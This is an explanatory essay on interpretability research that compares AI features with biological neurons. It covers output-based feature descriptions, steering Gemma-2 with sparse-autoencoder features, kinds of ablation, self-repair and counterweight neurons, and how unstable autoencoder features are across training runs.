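Many of the residual-stream features had therefore seemed dead only because the original texts did not contain the right inputs. This is an extreme version of Bolukbasi's problem, because the choice of dataset left these features with no label at all. But a feature counted as revived if any of 1,600 prompts activated it, even slightly, and many of those prompts were not natural text. To judge how much the output descriptions helped, we would also need to know how often the same number of random tokens would revive such features.

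The low success rate in the neuron layers fits the input test, where output-based descriptions did poorly for Gemma-2's neuron layers. A feature's output apparently indicates its inputs better in the residual stream than in neuron layers, though some of the other features may never activate on any text.

### Choosing features to steer

The distinction matters when someone tries to make a model write about a particular subject by increasing the activity of a feature whose label names that subject. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that many such features are poor choices for this.

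Each feature has an input score and an output score. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that also appear among the top 20 tokens in its vocabulary projection. The output score measures how much strong steering with the feature raises the probability of a highly ranked token from that projection after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Of 6,800 features in two sizes of Gemma-2, few scored highly on both.

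In the first half of each model's layers, features typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. Roughly the last third had the reverse pattern, and in the layers between, both scores were low. For example, one feature in layer 8 was active on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Steering with it had no useful effect at lower strengths, and at very high strength the model repeated "school", as though continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 whose projection favoured "hair" had an input score of zero, but steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

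A feature's inputs and effects can be related even when its input score is low. The score compares exact tokens, and the token a model should predict next often differs from the one it has just read. A feature that is active on "peanut" and promotes "butter" would have an input score of zero, even though the two words are obviously connected. The low overlap in late layers therefore exaggerates the difference in meaning between inputs and effects.

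When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9, steered texts contained roughly twice as many words from the features' projections. This comparison is somewhat circular because the output score depends on whether steering promotes those words. A better test is AxBench, a benchmark that grades steered answers on whether they include a chosen concept, stay fluent and follow the user's instructions.

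| Gemma-2 9B on AxBench | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered results, the filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the original AxBench results. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked much better.

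Liu and colleagues compared this filter with one based on their agent's descriptions of both sides, using layer 20 of the smaller Gemma-2 2B and 500 concept-feature pairs. Their filter's score, averaged over different proportions of features kept, was 30.5% higher than the output-score filter's and 23.2% higher than the score with no filter. By these figures, the output-score filter did slightly worse than no filter, so its benefit may depend on the model or the test conditions.

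Other research suggests that a good description of a feature's inputs is a poor guide to steering with it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a slight negative correlation between how well descriptions predict a feature's activity and how well its effects can be explained. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that the correlation between interpretability and usefulness for steering disappears or becomes negative among the features that steer best. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) concludes that it is not enough to pick the features whose activity is most strongly associated with the desired behaviour.

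Input descriptions are still useful despite these correlations, because a person deciding when a feature should be active needs to know its inputs.

### What output descriptions leave out

Descriptions drawn from outputs can also miss what a feature does. Vocabulary projection and token change both describe effects as lists of tokens, so they work poorly for features that don't correspond naturally to words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention features that represent a token's position in a text. Someone reading the activating texts could easily describe such a feature as "active near the start of a document", but might find that impossible to guess from the words it promotes. Entropy neurons, which favour almost no particular token, are another example.

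Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that vocabulary projection did worse on the output test in early layers than in later ones, as one would expect of a method that misses indirect effects. They also acknowledge that their output test is fairly noisy and that output-based descriptions depend on the wording of the prompt for the language model that writes them.

A single output description may also mislead if a feature does different things in different texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) raises this concern and proposes measuring how consistent a feature's effects are across the contexts where it is active. Token change averages over random passages, and the feature would normally be inactive in many of them. Suppose a feature raises the score of "bank" by 4 in texts about rivers and lowers it by 4 in texts about money. If both kinds are equally common, the average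 change is zero, even though the feature has a strong effect in each.

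## What does removing a unit from an AI model show?

Unlike the token-change measure, setting a feature to zero affects the model only on texts where the feature was active. Like a lesion in an animal, it also tests whether the model depends on the feature for a task.

A researcher who removes a unit from a model must still choose a number to replace its output, because later layers add up their inputs. The choice affects what the experiment measures.

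### What replaces the unit

The usual replacements are zero (zero ablation), the unit's average activity over many inputs (mean ablation) and its activity on some other input (resample ablation). Suppose a model judges whether statements are true, and one of its neurons has an activity of 6 on true statements, 4 on false ones and 3 on average over ordinary text. Each replacement then asks a different question:

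| New activity | Question |
|---|---|
| 0 | Does the model need any activity from this neuron? |
| 3, the average over ordinary text | Does the model need the neuron to respond specially to these statements? |
| 5, the average over the statements | Does the model use the neuron to tell true statements from false ones? |
| 4 on a true statement, 6 on a false one | Does the answer change when the neuron's signal is reversed? |

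If setting the neuron to 0 causes many errors but setting it to 5 causes none, the model needs the neuron's usual level of activity but not its information about truth. In the terms of the birdsong experiments, the neuron is permissive for the task.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. If a neuron has activity a on one statement and a′ on a matching statement with the opposite answer, then replacing a with v gives a dose of

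λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

The dose is 1 for the neuron's normal activity, 0 for the midpoint, and −1 for the activity from the opposite statement. For a true statement in the example, m is 5 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to 0 gives a dose of −5, which is five times as far below the midpoint as its activity on a real false statement. For a false statement, setting it to 0 gives a dose of +5, which exaggerates the correct signal. Zeroing the neuron could therefore make the model worse on true statements and better on false ones, and its average performance might barely change.

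The most damaging replacement for a unit's output varies by network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that zeroing units in an image network did less damage than setting them to their average. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zeroing as more damaging in transformers, because it can put later components into states they don't normally reach. One likely reason is that the image network used ReLU, which often outputs exactly zero, whereas an attention head rarely outputs a vector of zeros.

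*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a unit's activity with the constant that harms the model's performance least. If even that constant makes the model worse, the model must use the way the unit's activity varies from input to input.

### Are selective units important?

Morcos and colleagues used zero ablation to test an assumption behind much work on single units, that a unit tuned to one kind of image is especially important. They measured a unit's selectivity for a class of images as

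selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to a single class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and measured each unit's importance by how much the network's loss on test images increased. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with importance (0.095). In one that sorted small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though mainly in the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, selective units were no more important than the rest. Morcos and colleagues suggested that studying highly selective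 units, or searching for the input that excites a unit most, might be misleading. However, they tested selectivity only for whole classes, not for features such as wheels or fur.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance doesn't show what a unit does. They studied AlexNet, an early image network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. One unit responded most strongly to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point fall in one class lowers the average by only about 0.06 points (23/365).

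In the last convolutional layer, removing a single unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points for more than half of the units. Some of these drops could be due to chance, since each is the largest across 365 classes and each class had only 200 test images. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of units, and found that the largest drops were smaller. They also removed several units in turn, choosing those that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing ten of these units lowered accuracy on the class by more than 40 points on average, while removing units at random made almost no difference.

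Removing a more selective unit tended to impair recognition of its most affected class more. But a unit's effects did not always match a class label. In a version of AlexNet trained to recognise objects, removing a unit that responded to signs on a white background impaired recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. "Sign detector" seems a reasonable description of this unit's inputs, but someone who knew only the class that activated it most would have missed part of its effect.

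Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected that removing a unit from a finished network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They changed selectivity during training instead, by having the network minimise

classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. In a network trained on 200 kinds of object, discouraging selectivity reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. When average selectivity was reduced to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in normal training. Strongly encouraging selectivity cut accuracy to about 25%. In another network, reducing selectivity about twentyfold lowered accuracy by only about two points.

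Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had just moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units. The most selective combinations they could find had also become less selective.

These results don't contradict Zhou's. AlexNet relied on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms, but a network that had never developed such a unit might recognise them in another way. Similarly, a version of Lehky and Sejnowski's shape-from-shading network without hidden units did fairly well. Selective units may also matter more while a network is learning. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that they are important in the first rounds of training.

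### Why a model can lose a component and hardly change

Language models complicate ablation further through self-repair, in which later components offset some of the damage within the same run. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = change in score − change in the removed component's direct effect

For example, suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token. If removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

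In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's top answer.

For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the top answer's score by less than the layer's direct effect, even though the ablation also deprived later layers of information. Later layers compensated in two ways. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more than before, as when layer 20 partly made up for the loss of layer 18. Also, some late layers of neurons normally reduced the top answer's score, and they reduced it less after the ablation. In the middle of the model, the two changes together restored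 about 70% of the lost score.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout therefore cannot be the whole explanation for self-repair, though earlier researchers had suspected it was the cause.

The two responses can give the same measurement for very different reasons. The earlier "war" neuron directly added 4 to the score for "war", and a later neuron responded by subtracting 2. Compare this counterweight with a backup neuron that contributes only when the first neuron is missing:

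| | First neuron | Later neuron | Score for "war" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight, intact | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Counterweight, first neuron removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Backup, first neuron removed | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In both cases, the ablation removes a direct effect of 4 but lowers the score by only 2, so self-repair is 2. But the counterweight has merely stopped subtracting, because the signal it subtracts from is gone, so it has not repaired anything.

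Rushing and Nanda tested several models for self-repair on ordinary text by removing one attention head at a time. Self-repair was common but usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that a head's average poorly predicted the amount on any single token. Sometimes the remaining components more than made up for the loss, and the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair came from normalisation, which involves no later neuron or head. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and all the remaining scores grow. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and nothing else changes,

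change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that, in many layers, normalisation offset an average of about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough, and elsewhere give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which would be a smaller amount. The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in a small model, normalisation's divisor shrank on 91% of the examined tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

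Another part of the repair came from neurons that act like the counterweight in the table. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but they differed between prompts. For one head, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

### Counterweights in newer models

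Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, and that most of it comes from counterweights. They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, using pairs of true and false statements. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half the difference in score between the correct and incorrect answers. The researchers changed the activity of these core neurons in steps and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the correct answer.

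A backup that switches on when the core fails should do little until the core's signal falls below some level. A counterweight should respond in proportion to the signal all along. For 68 of the 81 units, the contribution followed a straight line reliably different from flat:

contribution = baseline + γλ

The slope γ was negative for 52 units, the counterweights, and positive for 16, which passed on the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at half doses. The typical error was within 9% of a unit's range. When they reversed the core's signal strongly enough, some counterweights began to support the correct answer, as one would expect, because opposing a wrong signal helps the right answer.

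A straight line only partly distinguishes between the two explanations. A backup would have the same slope as the counterweight if its contribution rose steadily from 0 to 2 as the first neuron's fell from 4 to 0. The stronger evidence is that the counterweights shown in detail already opposed the correct answer in the intact model.

The experiment also does not fully support the claim of a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues used one narrow task, and they chose the later units because the units' output vectors favoured or suppressed words for truth or falsity. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads they could affect followed the rule, and all seven acted as counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the repair they checked in the larger models, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. The two groups ablated different components, which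 may account for some of that gap.

Layers also often seem to counteract each other when nothing has been ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with a typical cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing output. The next layer's response changed almost linearly with the size of the previous layer's output.

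The reversal was selective, with the next layer almost completely cancelling some directions and strengthening others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several possible features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. In "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million" for the last group of digits, and the next might remove the wrong ones. They did not test this idea directly. Corrections between neighbouring layers can't explain all self-repair, because researchers had already found self-repair in GPT-2, where these corrections were absent.

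Both 2026 papers studied fairly small open models, so they don't show how much self-repair occurs in the strongest current models.

### Borrowing a test from brain imaging

Neuroscientists often locate language areas in a person's brain by comparing its activity during sentences and during a control, such as lists of invented words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues adapted this test in *The LLM language network* (2025) to select the units in language models that responded more to language. They then compared the effect of ablating those units with that of ablating randomly chosen units. Ablating the selected units significantly impaired the models on language tasks, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025).

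The ablation makes this better evidence than selectivity alone. The random control is useful because removing enough units of any kind will eventually damage a model, but it is fairly weak. Random units may be less active or have smaller outgoing weights, and removing them would then change less whatever their function. The follow-up paper applies the method to mathematics and to reasoning about other people's thoughts in 16 models, and adds a comparison with the units least active during the task. If removing those did as much harm, the imaging test would not be finding the units that matter.

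*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) describes a similar experiment on grammar in Llama-3. The table shows how often a word's part-of-speech label changed after the ablation:

| | Selected neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Nouns | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Adjectives | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Adverbs | 37% | 0.85% |

Removing neurons in general can't explain so large a difference. But showing that the neurons for verbs are specific to verbs also requires measuring how much their removal affects nouns, as in a double dissociation.

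### When removing neurons improves performance

Li, Pang and colleagues (*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, 2026) looked for neurons that make a model worse at a task. They tested three older models, two versions of LLaMA 2 and one of Baichuan 2, on four kinds of multiple-choice question, from identifying names to common-sense reasoning. For each task, they used gradients on five example questions to estimate which neurons raised or lowered the probability of the correct answer. They asked each question three times with the choices in different orders, so that a preference for a particular letter was less likely to be mistaken for knowledge.

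They then set the 100 most harmful neurons to zero, about 0.03% of the neurons in the smaller models, and tested the models on 100 other questions per task. Averaged over the four tasks, accuracy rose by 10.8% in the smaller LLaMA 2, 19.3% in Baichuan 2 and 3.7% in the larger LLaMA 2. These are relative increases, so a rise of 10.8% would take a model from 50% to 55.4%. In separate comparisons, intervening on either random neurons or the most active neurons improved average accuracy by less than 1%, so high activity was a poor guide to which neurons mattered.

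The harmful neurons may still be useful. Li and colleagues found that the same neuron could help with one task and hinder another, so removing it permanently might only move the errors to other tasks. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that removing a unit some classes depended on slightly improved performance on others. A counterweight would also look harmful in this kind of test, because it lowers the correct answer's score, but it might prevent overconfidence on harder questions.

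Lesions can improve performance in animals too. Li and colleagues cite a study in which rats with damage resembling Parkinson's disease had better working memory after a lesion to the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain. As with the Sprague effect, this improvement does not mean that the structure is useless in a healthy animal.

### How far ablation resembles a lesion

Ablating a unit in a model avoids the unintended damage that experiments on tissue can cause. A drug can spread to neighbouring cells and a lesion can cut fibres that are only passing through, but a researcher working on a model changes only the numbers they choose. They can also run the same input with and without the unit, then restore the unit exactly. Ablation can also have unintended effects, though, because a neuron may carry several features in superposition, and removing it affects all of them.

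An ablated model also doesn't recover over days or weeks, since its weights don't change as it runs. Self-repair starts over on every run and never improves with practice. Lasting recovery requires someone to change the model. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed about 80% of the filters in the most important layers of an image network and still brought its performance back to within 4 percentage points of the original.

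A language model can now sometimes make such a change itself. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that wrote code to find and repair damage in a copy of itself. Smaller models could not do this. None of the repaired weights in the damaged rows matched its original value. The repair is perhaps closer to an engineer's than to recovery from a lesion, because the model that made it was intact.

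Redundancy is as much of a problem in models as in brains, and self-repair can hide the importance of even a unit without a duplicate. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is often tolerable when the aim is only to find the main components in a task. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually stand out even after partial repair. Components of middling importance are easier to misjudge. Removing units in groups can help, as it did in AlexNet.

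Ablation can also disturb intact parts of the model, much as silencing Nif disrupted HVC in the zebra finches. It is more like a sudden injection of muscimol than a permanent lesion, because the later layers have no chance to adjust. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the LayerNorm divisor at its original value. A researcher can also isolate the unit's direct effect by holding every later component at its original activity. Physiologists have no equivalent method, though it puts the model in another state that it would never reach by itself.

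Showing that a model needs a unit does not show that the unit computes the answer, just as it did not for the microprocessor's transistors. If removing the neurons selected for verbs changes how a model labels verbs, those neurons may identify verbs, carry information that another part uses to identify verbs, or supply a level of activity that later layers need. Comparing different replacements for the neurons' activity can help test the last possibility, and tracing their connections can help test the other two. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, found that a later unit usually responded more strongly to the core neurons when its incoming weights were better aligned with their outgoing weights, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But the alignment did not show whether the unit would oppose or reinforce the signal, so they still needed the experiment.

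## Where does the comparison between neurons and AI features break down?

Ahmad and colleagues could run the experiment they needed, but in 1990, when Lehky and Sejnowski published the full account of their network, no physiologist could map the projective field of a single neuron in the cortex. This difference in access strongly favours AI research. In other ways AI features are harder to study, because a feature is less clearly defined than a cell and its connections are harder to identify.

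### What full access settles

Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* also lists noise-free recordings and neurons that never tire among the advantages of studying artificial networks. Any researcher can return to exactly the same neuron later. Olah and his collaborators, for example, all know one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas a physiologist soon loses contact with a cell, and nobody else can record from it.

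Chettih and Harvey would have needed thousands of repeats to measure one neuron's effect on another, but two runs of a neural network are enough to measure a unit's effect on every later unit for a given input.

Image networks also apply the same neuron at every position in a picture, which leaves fewer distinct neurons to study. Olah compares about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex with about 1,000 in the early layers of InceptionV1. Language models reuse their neurons at every token, but even GPT-2 XL, which is small by today's standards, has about 300,000 neurons.

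Researchers also know every weight in an artificial network. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) points out that a connectome shows only which weights are not zero. The missing values may be partly why the simulation of the worm's network failed. A language model's weights are known exactly, so if a prediction about its internal activity fails, the fault must lie in the approximation or the theory.

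However, access to every part of a network does not provide a theory of how it works. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the study of neural networks as a reversal of ordinary science. Physicists look for a formal description of what they observe, whereas interpretability researchers already have a complete formal description and do experiments to understand it. The microprocessor study also began with a complete description of the system.

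### Units that depend on the tool

A neuron is a physical cell, and it exists even if neuroscientists disagree about whether single neurons are the right unit of explanation. An AI feature comes from a particular sparse autoencoder, and another autoencoder trained on the same model may not contain it.

Artificial neurons would be more definite units than features, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron that responds to five things connects to another that responds to five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between those things.

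Superposition explains why a network might arrange itself this way. Suppose that a residual stream has only two dimensions but must carry three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0),  d₂ = (−½, √3/2),  d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of these three directions is −½. When feature 1 alone is active, with a strength of 1, reading the stream along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the correct answer. When features 1 and 2 are active together, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both features appear at half strength. The arrangement saves space with little error if features rarely occur together. But neither coordinate of the stream corresponds to a single feature. The first coordinate, for example, changes with all three.

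There is good evidence that directions can be better units than neurons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, showed 560 people a set of images that strongly activated a unit in an image network and asked which of two other images belonged with the set. People did better when the unit was a direction extracted from a layer than when it was a single neuron, especially in the deepest layers. The network's decisions also relied more on the directions. However, the experimenters had to choose how many directions to extract, and they chose ten.

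The choice matters because features change with the size of the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

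The penalty on activity encourages this merging. Suppose that "blue" and "square" have directions of length 1 at right angles, and that a blue square activates each with a strength of 1. Two separate features then have a total activity of 2. A single "blue square" feature, with a direction of length 1 halfway between them, produces the same vector with an activity of √2, or about 1.4. The combined feature therefore incurs a smaller penalty, even if the model itself handles colour and shape separately.

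Features can also split as the autoencoder grows. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger autoencoder, including one for letters and one for digits.

Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. When they added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller one was incomplete. Others made it worse because they duplicated features that were already there. The researchers also trained an autoencoder on the decoder directions of another one, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many features in the large autoencoders were therefore not basic units. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a uniquely correct set of features exists.

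Even two autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same data, can learn different features because their training starts from different random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another autoencoder, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing the stable features harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

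Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activity in every autoencoder, so they were not just noise. How that region was divided into individual features depended on the training run.

For a projective field, what matters is whether matching features have matching effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two image models. Li paired the features of two autoencoders by their decoder directions, removed each feature of a pair separately, and compared the changes in the model's output:

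error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

Here δ is the change from removing the first feature, δ′ is the change from removing its match, and the sums cover all the test images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, meaning the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first. The pass rates were 12%, 41% and 70% in three combinations of model, layer and autoencoder size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches.

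A feature's label or measured effects may apply to only one autoencoder. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking whether the feature also appears in other autoencoders. Physiologists have no equivalent problem with a cell, although another animal will not have exactly the same one.

Neurons may be better units because, as Whittington and Dorrell argue, each biological constraint removes a way of rearranging a network without changing what it computes. The residual stream retains much of that freedom. In a model without normalisation, rotating the stream, along with every weight that writes to it or reads from it, leaves the outputs unchanged, so the stream's coordinates have no special meaning.

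A sparse autoencoder has constraints like the brain's, in that its features cannot have negative activity and its training favours low activity. But an energy budget acts on the brain itself, whereas researchers impose the autoencoder's constraints on their description of the model, so the model itself may not divide its work the way these constraints favour.

### A stream that every later layer can read

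A neuron's axon reaches particular cells, so anatomists can list its possible direct targets. A unit in a transformer adds a vector to the residual stream, which every later layer can read. This makes it a little like the worm neuron RID, whose neuropeptides can affect any cell with the right receptor.

In the toy network with an edge output and a slant output, two units had identical activity but different functions because their connections led to different places. Two features at the same layer cannot differ in that way. If they add the same vector to the same tokens, every later layer receives the same thing from both, so their effects are identical. Any difference in function must come from when they are active or which vector they add.

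Li's results fit this closely. For about 99% of pairs, what the two matched features added at their own layer correctly predicted whether the pair would pass. But small differences can grow in later layers. In one pair, the error was only 0.18 at the features' own layer but 0.45 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on new images.

The shared stream makes a unit's output simpler than a bipolar cell's, which had different time courses in different ganglion cells. But it also makes "downstream partner" harder to define. Counting every later unit whose incoming weights partly match the unit's output vector would include far too many. In the two-dimensional example, three features share two dimensions, so a later unit that reads feature 2 also receives −½ from feature 1, even if the two are otherwise unrelated.

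In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such connections in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. When they wrote out every connection between its tokens, positions, features and outputs separately, they got about 331 million virtual weights.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the token "IN" should lead to "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight could only harm the model's predictions, but it did little damage because signals along other paths outweighed it. Reading the largest weights as a list of partners would therefore have put a false partner first.

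Turner, Wu and Batson therefore measured how much each weight affected the model's predictions on real text. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, so most of the apparent partners hardly mattered. For a sample of weights, they also measured whether each one improved or worsened the predictions. Nearly half improved them on average, although many of those effects were too small to be sure of.

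A useful definition of a unit's downstream partners is the units that respond to it on real inputs in a way that affects the output. Which units qualify depends on the texts used in the test. Physiologists also have to measure which connections matter, but they start with a much shorter list of candidates than AI researchers, who have the advantage of being able to calculate every entry on theirs.

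### Mixed signs

Most neurons in the brain either excite all the cells they contact or inhibit them all, a regularity related to Dale's principle. An artificial unit can have both positive and negative outgoing weights, like the sign units in the shading network. A neuron would need at least one extra cell to produce both effects, just as a bipolar cell needs amacrine cells to inhibit its targets.

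A physiologist who identifies a cell's type usually knows the sign of its direct effects, while an AI researcher must check the sign for each target. A list of the tokens that a feature promotes leaves out the tokens it directly suppresses. In the tiny transformer, a feature for Chinese text promoted the bytes that begin Chinese characters and suppressed tokens such as "European". The promoted and suppressed tokens suggest the same label for this feature, but they could suggest different labels for another.

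Negative input weights can also be essential to a unit. Another feature in the same model was active on line breaks in computer code, but its direct weight from the line-break token was weak, and its strongest negative weights came from other kinds of blank space. The attention mechanism supplied most of the excitation whenever the text looked like code, and the negative weights kept the feature from activating on tokens other than line breaks. Its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but these were misleading because two paths from position nearly cancelled each other.

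The sign of a feature's weight to an output token is also relative, because a language model's probabilities depend only on the differences between token scores. If "war" and "peace" are the only tokens, raising the score of "war" by 4 has the same effect on the probabilities as raising it by 2 and lowering the score of "peace" by 2. A feature can therefore make a word less likely without a negative weight to it, by raising the scores of other words.

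### Targets without known meanings

Lehky and Sejnowski could describe units by their outputs because they had chosen what the outputs meant. Muscles and output tokens also have known meanings. But in a middle layer, most of a unit's targets are other units that nobody has labelled. If feature A excites feature B, explaining A requires explaining B. If B's function also depends on its outputs, explaining B requires explaining the features it affects.

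According to Voss and colleagues, the recurring difficulty in reading weights is that researchers can see every number but must still work out what each one connects.

In a transformer, this regress must end, because every path reaches the output tokens after a fixed number of layers. One reply is to ignore the intermediate units and measure a unit's effect on the tokens. This works well for units near the end of a model, but for earlier units, the combined effect of all the paths can hide what the unit does.

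Voss and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1, where some units detect a boundary between a finely patterned area and a smooth one. These units receive input from two kinds of detector, one for a pattern on the left and one for a pattern on the right. Suppose an early unit excites the left detector with a weight of 1 and inhibits the right detector with a weight of −1, and the boundary unit adds the two detectors' outputs. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the early unit seems to have no influence on the boundary unit.

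But the detectors use ReLU, so usually only one is active. The early unit excites the boundary unit when the left detector is active and inhibits it when the right detector is active. Both effects are real, but they cancel when added together. It would be hard to explain when each occurs without describing the detectors in between.

Another reply is to label the intermediate units by their inputs. Voss and colleagues compare this to naming the variables in a program whose original names are missing. Olah and colleagues used such labels to check their account of InceptionV1's curve detectors. The units that receive input from these detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as expected if the detectors signal curves.

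This brings back the weakness of input-side descriptions, one step later. The reasoning isn't completely circular, though, because the labels of many connected units have to be consistent with each other, so a wrong label should cause a conflict somewhere. But labels can be consistent and still be wrong, especially if they all come from the same set of images.

A stronger test, which does not depend on the labels, is to rebuild the units from an account of how they work. Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a group of curve detectors by hand, following their own account, and the new units behaved much like the originals. Their account was therefore detailed enough to build a working copy, although other accounts might also pass this test.

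The regress is shortest in a model like the tiny transformer, where only one layer of features separates the input tokens from the output tokens. It is worse in the cortex, where signals travel in loops and no fixed number of steps leads to a muscle. A remaining option is to start with a theory of the task and look for units that carry out its steps, which is one of the main things some researchers want AI to borrow from neuroscience.

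### Should AI researchers borrow from neuroscience?

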